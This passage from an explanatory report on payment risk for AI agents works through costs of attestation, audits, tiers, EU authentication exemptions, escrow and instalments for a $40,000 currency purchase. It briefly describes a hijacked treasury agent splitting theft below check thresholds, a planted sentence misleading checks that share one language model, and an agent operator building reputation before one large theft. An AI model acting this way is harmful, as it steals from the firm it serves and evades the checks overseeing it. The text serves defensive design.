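A regular customer might reach a different answer, because one audit can cover many orders. On these figures the audit saves $120 per $40,000 conversion, so it pays for itself after 25. But if the firm makes five conversions a week and the operator rewrites its prompt every week, each audit saves only $600 before it goes out of date. Reading an existing report is cheaper. If it takes $100 of staff time and lowers the risk just as much, it's worth doing for any order above about $33,000.

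Ethereum's ERC-8004 standard describes its trust models as tiered, "with security proportional to value at risk", from ordering pizza at the low end to medical diagnosis at the high end. In this example, security rises in jumps rather than in proportion. The best set of checks is the same for a $700 transaction as for a $900,000 one, because no available check costs between $5 and $3,000.

The firm should also compare every total with the cost of not using the agent. Suppose the market rate is 0.90 euros to the dollar, the currency agent offers 0.895 and the firm's bank offers 0.891. If the firm sends the whole $40,000 at once, the agent would deliver 160 euros more than the bank, worth about $178. Checks and expected losses come to $165, so using the agent gains the firm only about $13.

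### Guessed probabilities

Nobody can measure the chance that an unknown agent will steal $40,000, so the firm should ask how wrong its guess could be before the choice changes. Attestation costs $4 more than the identity and reputation checks, so at $40,000 it's worth buying if it lowers the chance of loss by more than 0.01 percentage points. In the invented figures, attestation lowers that chance by 0.6 points, so the guess could be almost sixty times too high and attestation would still be worth buying.

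To justify its $2,995 cost, the audit would have to lower the risk by about 7.5 percentage points. That's impossible if the remaining risk is only 0.4 percent, but the true risk might be much higher. Even if the currency agent's 48 successes in 50 conversions are genuine, its failure rate could be above 13 percent. If the risk after attestation were 9 percent and an audit cut it to 1 percent, the audit would reduce the expected loss by $3,200, which is more than it costs. But the total expected cost would still be $3,400, and the firm would do much better to give up the $178 and use its bank.

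The risk may also rise with the amount. An operator may be waiting for one large order to steal, so a loss rate measured on $200 purchases is likely to be too low for a $40,000 payment. In that case, the thresholds for stronger checks should be lower than the formula gives.

### Split payments

Attackers can keep their payments below a published threshold. If the firm runs no checks below $100, an attacker who has hijacked its treasury agent can move $40,000 in 405 payments of $99 or less. A daily limit for each payee wouldn't stop this, because the firm hasn't checked the identity of anyone it pays less than $100 and can't tell whether 405 payees are really one person. The limit has to cover all the firm's unchecked payments together, for example $500 a day.

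Attackers can also stay just below a threshold. Sharif's payment-trust draft checks for several payments above 85 percent of the limit within an hour, so an attacker can avoid this check by keeping each payment at 84 percent. Random checks are harder to avoid. If the firm demands attestation for a random tenth of payments between $500 and $667, an attacker who makes 20 of them has a 12 percent chance of never having to provide it.

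### Losses the firm can't survive

Expected loss is an average, and a firm can go bankrupt before its results average out. With 250 conversions a year and a 0.4 percent risk of total loss on each, the firm should expect to lose $40,000 a year, and it has a 63 percent chance of at least one total loss. A loss that a large company could absorb might leave a small one unable to make payroll.

Economists often allow for this by valuing money by its logarithm, so that losing half of one's money is equally bad for rich and poor. By that measure, a 0.4 percent chance of losing $40,000 is as bad as a certain loss of about $160 for a company with many millions, $320 for a firm with $50,000, and $600 for a firm with $41,000.

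A hard cap is simpler. The firm decides how much it could lose in one day and still pay its bills, and never puts more than that at risk. It then applies the expected-loss rule below the cap.

### Checks that fail together

Multiplying the error rates of several checks gives their combined error rate only if the checks fail independently. Suppose each of three checks misses a fraudulent agent 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it 0.1 percent of the time. But if half of each check's misses come from one cause common to all three, such as a stolen key, all three miss it about 5 percent of the time, or fifty times as often.

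Checks that rely on AI agents are likely to share a weakness. The firm's treasury agent, the validator that reruns the order and the program that audits the code might all use the same language model, and one planted sentence could then mislead all three. Tomašev and colleagues call heavy reliance on a few models a "cognitive monoculture" and warn that it could cause failures to cascade through a market. Credentials and scores can share a weakness too. Hood notes that an attacker who takes over a score's issuer can give any agent any score, and suggests combining scores from several independent issuers.

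The EU's rules for authenticating payers require a payment company to ensure that a breach of one element, such as a password, doesn't weaken the others. If the customer uses one phone for several elements, the company has to separate them inside the phone and guard against tampering.

The firm can apply the same test by listing the key, company, model and data source that each check relies on. If two checks share an entry, the firm should give little credit to the second. A person's approval belongs on the list too, because a treasurer who reads only the treasury agent's summary will be misled whenever the agent is.

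### Tiers T0 to T3

Hu and Rong match checks to stakes by sorting actions into four tiers:

| Tier | Actions | Main requirements | Use of reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Public queries, drafts | The agent's own description, any available credentials, read-only access | May guide the choice of agent but must not block access |
| T1 | Limited changes, small reversible payments | Signed instructions, narrow permissions, lasting receipts, a small refundable bond | A minimum score relaxes a newcomer's limits |
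| T2 | Actions with serious consequences | Attestation, a proof or several validators for every transaction; short-lived permissions; a stake or insurance to match the worst loss | May rank eligible agents but can't replace a proof |
| T3 | Critical or life-critical actions | All available mechanisms, including official credentials, redundant agents or several signatures, human control and limits that nobody can override | Not specified |

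The platform has to enforce the tiers. If an agent attempts an action that could do more harm than its current tier allows, the platform holds the action and requires the stronger checks before letting it proceed.

Hu and Rong give no dollar amounts, but an irreversible $40,000 payment to a stranger clearly belongs in T2. The tier and the expected-loss rule therefore both lead to attestation, but they differ on the stake. T2 requires a stake that matches the worst-case loss, whereas the rule justifies one only if it costs less than the losses it prevents. Under the deterrence inequality, even a $40,000 stake deters theft only if detection is certain.

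Tiers are better suited to harm that has no agreed price. A firm can't sensibly enter a patient's death as *V*, and T3 doesn't require it to. Tiers are also easier for ordinary code to apply and for an auditor to inspect. But everything within a tier gets the same treatment, so a $5,000 payment might need the same proof as a $500,000 one. A firm can combine the two methods by using the expected-loss rule to set the tier boundaries a few times a year and having its software apply the tiers to each payment.

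### Graduated authority

Tomašev and colleagues adjust the checks to the agent as well as to the task. In their scheme of graduated authority, agents with little trust face caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while agents with a strong reputation work with minimal intervention. They treat reputation as a public record and trust as a threshold set by the relying party, so an agent with an excellent reputation can still fall short of the firm's threshold for a $40,000 transaction.

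Permissions depend on the task too. For routine work that is easy to undo, an agent can hold standing permissions based on its certificates or score. For high-stakes work, it gets access only for the duration of the task, and sometimes needs a person's approval. An agent that delegates part of its work may pass on only the permissions that part needs. If its score drops suddenly or a monitor flags suspicious behaviour, a circuit breaker cancels its permissions along the whole chain of agents.

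They also propose a threshold below which an agent skips these steps, because negotiating and verifying a trivial task can cost more than the task is worth. The $100 cutoff in the invented example is one such threshold.

### EU payment limits that depend on fraud rates

The EU already links the amount of checking on ordinary payments to measured fraud. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) governs strong customer authentication, in which payers prove who they are with at least two of three things: something they know, something they have and something they are. Authentication produces a code that becomes invalid if the amount or payee changes.

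Payment companies may skip authentication for online payments of up to €30 if they also limit the payments made since the customer last authenticated, either to €100 in total or to five payments. The regulation counts only earlier payments toward these limits, so read literally, it allows a thief to take up to €130 under the first limit or €180 under the second before authentication stops the next payment. The limits keep the loss small by preventing a thief from repeating €30 payments indefinitely.

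For larger payments, a company can use an exemption that depends on its own fraud rate. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets the limits:

| Largest exempt payment | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

This is close to an expected-loss rule, as multiplying each rate by its amount shows. If exempt payments were as risky as the average, the expected fraud loss would be at most 15 cents on the largest exempt card payment and 2.5 cents on the largest exempt transfer. A company that reduces fraud can skip authentication for larger payments, which gives it a reason to invest in prevention.

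The way the company has to calculate the rate makes it harder to manipulate. *Calculation of fraud rates*, the UK version of the same article, requires the company to divide the value of fraudulent remote payments by the value of all remote payments, and to count the fraud even if someone recovered the money. The company also can't calculate a separate rate for each size of payment. In an example from the European Banking Authority's *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)*, a company with a rate of 0.10 percent across all its remote card payments may exempt only those up to €100.

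Even with a low average, the company must authenticate the payer if it detects malware, a known fraud pattern, unusual spending or certain other warning signs. An auditor must examine its method and reported rates every year, and the auditor must be external in the first year and at least every three years after that. But this exemption doesn't limit the total across payments, so a thief could split €2,000 into four payments of €500, and the company would have to notice the unusual pattern.

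These rules are still in force, but a new payment law is close to replacing them. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on the law on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. As of 2 November, the law still needed a second reading in Parliament, signature and publication. According to PwC Legal, the new rules will apply 21 months after the law enters into force, so if it entered into force in January 2027, they would apply from about October 2028. The exemptions may change by then, because Sartor and Orban, in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expect new technical standards, including exemption criteria, 12 months after the law enters into force.

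The firm can copy the method but not the figures. At 0.90 euros to the dollar, its $40,000 payment is 72 times the €500 limit. Strong authentication also shows only that the payer approved the payment, not that the payee will deliver. A firm with a few hundred conversions a year can't establish rates this low. By the formula for clean audit tests, it would need about 30,000 fraud-free payments to be 95 percent confident that its fraud rate is below 0.01 percent. A card network or a large marketplace could gather that much evidence and use it to set limits for agents.

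### Should a good reputation reduce checking?

Hu and Rong say that a good reputation should never exempt an agent from core safety checks. They would use reputation to rank agents, set rate limits and decide how often to run secondary checks, and would demand more proofs or audits when an agent's score falls. Tomašev and colleagues write that higher trust lets the relying party spend less on monitoring and verification.

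Tomašev and colleagues also want "safety floors", meaning checks on financial transactions that nobody may skip to save time or money. They fear that without these floors, agents would compete by cutting safety. The two sides therefore disagree only about the checks above the floor.

The expected-loss rule helps to settle whether a good record justifies skipping attestation. Suppose a good record halves every probability in the invented table. Attestation then becomes worthwhile at about $1,333 instead of $667, but it's still by far the best choice for $40,000. To justify skipping it, the record would have to show a risk below roughly 0.01 percent, which again takes about 30,000 clean orders, all of a similar size. Even that wouldn't rule out an operator that was building up a good record in order to commit one large theft.

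An expensive check, by contrast, may be worthwhile only for riskier agents. If a check costs $60 and lowers the risk of losing a $40,000 payment to an unknown agent by 0.2 percentage points, it saves $80 on average. For an agent with half the risk, it saves only $40, so the firm should skip it. A good reputation can therefore justify fewer reference calls or less frequent audits, but not skipping a $4 attestation.

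The strongest reason to cut checks for trusted agents is that overseers who get too many requests start approving them by habit, as Tomašev and colleagues warn. A treasurer who sees 200 requests a day may miss the one that matters. This is a reason to ask people less often, but it doesn't apply to checks that ordinary code carries out.

European law gives more weight to the payer's own judgement than to a public score. Customers can put a payee on a list of trusted beneficiaries and then pay it any amount without authenticating. They must authenticate to add the payee, and the payment company must still monitor the payments. The firm could put a currency agent on a similar list after a year of its own good experience with the agent. It should still cap each payment, because an operator that knows it is on the list also knows that one theft would probably succeed.

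### Completing the currency purchase

Besides adding checks, the firm can change the deal so that less of the $40,000 is at risk. The table below uses the same invented risks and adds a fee of $1 for each instalment and $10 for escrow.

| Plan | Checks and fees | Most at risk | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One payment, with attestation | $5 | $40,000 | $160 | $165 |
| Eight instalments of $5,000, with attestation | $13 | $5,000 | $20 | $33 |
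| Escrow, with identity and reputation checks | $11 | $400 | $4 | $15 |

Escrow is cheapest because the operator gets the dollars only after at least 35,640 euros have arrived. The firm can then lose no more than about $400 through a poor rate, and the invented thresholds don't require attestation for a loss of that size. The firm should ask for escrow first. If the escrow fee were above $28, instalments would be cheaper.

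Suppose the operator refuses escrow because it has no euros of its own, but accepts instalments. Small instalments cost more in fees and large ones expose more money. If a dishonest operator can steal only one instalment, the best size for a total *T*, a fee *f* and a risk *p* is

√(*Tf*/*p*)

This comes to √(40,000 × 1/0.004), or about $3,160. Fees and expected losses total $28 with instalments of either $2,000 or $5,000. If each transfer takes up to an hour, $2,000 instalments could take twenty hours and $5,000 ones eight, so the firm chooses $5,000.

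Instalments protect much less against honest error. If each one had a separate 0.4 percent chance of going wrong and the firm stopped after the first loss, the expected loss would be about $158, only slightly less than with one payment. Instalments would still cap the loss at $5,000, and many honest operators would return money sent by mistake.

#### Order and time limits

The firm runs the quick automatic checks first, so that a worthless credential ends the process before anyone spends time on it. It leaves the offer until late because a quoted rate may be good for only a few minutes.

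| Step | Time allowed | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the operator and its mandate | 10 minutes | The key doesn't lead to a registered company, or a credential is out of date |
| 2. Check the attestation | 5 minutes | The code or prompt differs from the expected version, or no cloud company confirms the machine's location |
| 3. Get a signed offer | 10 minutes | The offer omits the receiving account, the minimum amount, the deadline or the governing law |
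| 4. Have a validator rerun the decision | 5 minutes | The venue, rate or receiving account differs |
| 5. Get the treasurer's approval | 10 minutes | The treasurer has doubts, or the operator doesn't confirm its account by telephone |
| 6. Send $5,000 and wait for the euros | 1 hour, up to eight times | Fewer than 4,455 euros arrive in time, or the agent asks to change the account |

The preparation takes at most 40 minutes and the payments at most eight hours. Running out of time on a check counts as a failure, and so does being pressured to skip one. After a failure, the software must not retry with a looser limit or move on to another unknown agent. Tomašev and colleagues also want a failure in a critical, irreversible task to end the task or go to a person. If the supplier needs the euros by Friday, the firm should start on Wednesday so that its bank has a day to do the conversion if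 a check fails.

This plan leaves out the reference calls because paying in instalments reduces the remaining expected loss to $20, and the calls would take an hour of staff time at $60. If the firm had to send the whole $40,000 at once, the calls would be worthwhile as long as they removed more than three eighths of the remaining risk.

#### Cap and approval

The payment provider enforces the spending cap, so a hijacked treasury agent can't raise it. The cap limits the agent to $5,000 outstanding, $40,000 in total and one receiving account, and it expires at the end of the day. The provider releases each instalment only after the bank has confirmed that the euros from the previous one have arrived.

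The treasurer approves the plan once instead of eight times. EU rules similarly allow one code to cover the total and the named payees in a batch of payments. The approval screen shows the company's name from the official register, the account, the minimum number of euros, the cap and the result of every check. These come directly from the checking programs, not from the treasury agent's summary.

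Ten minutes of the treasurer's time costs $10, half of the remaining expected loss. The approval might look barely worthwhile only because the cap keeps that loss low, and somebody other than the treasury agent has to set the cap. The treasurer must also be free to refuse. Tomašev and colleagues warn against including people who have no real control and are there only to take the blame.

#### What to record

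The firm keeps enough for an outsider to reconstruct the decision:

- the signed offer, the mandates and the agent's answer to the challenge
- the credentials, with the time of each revocation check
- the attestation report and the values the firm compared it with
- the inputs, seed and result of the rerun
- the treasurer's approval and exactly what the screen showed
- the bank's receipt for every instalment
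- the estimated costs and risks, and the reason for leaving out any check

If the firm keeps its estimates on file, an auditor can judge the decision by what the firm knew at the time rather than by the result, which depends partly on luck. After a few hundred deals, the firm can also compare its estimates with what happened.

Suppose the first five instalments each bring 4,475 euros, as promised, and the sixth brings 4,410. The provider's software stops the payments because the amount is below the minimum. The firm has received 26,785 euros for $30,000, and it converts the remaining $10,000 at its bank for 8,910 euros. The supplier gets its money on time, and the firm has a signed offer and a bank receipt to support its claim for the missing 65 euros.
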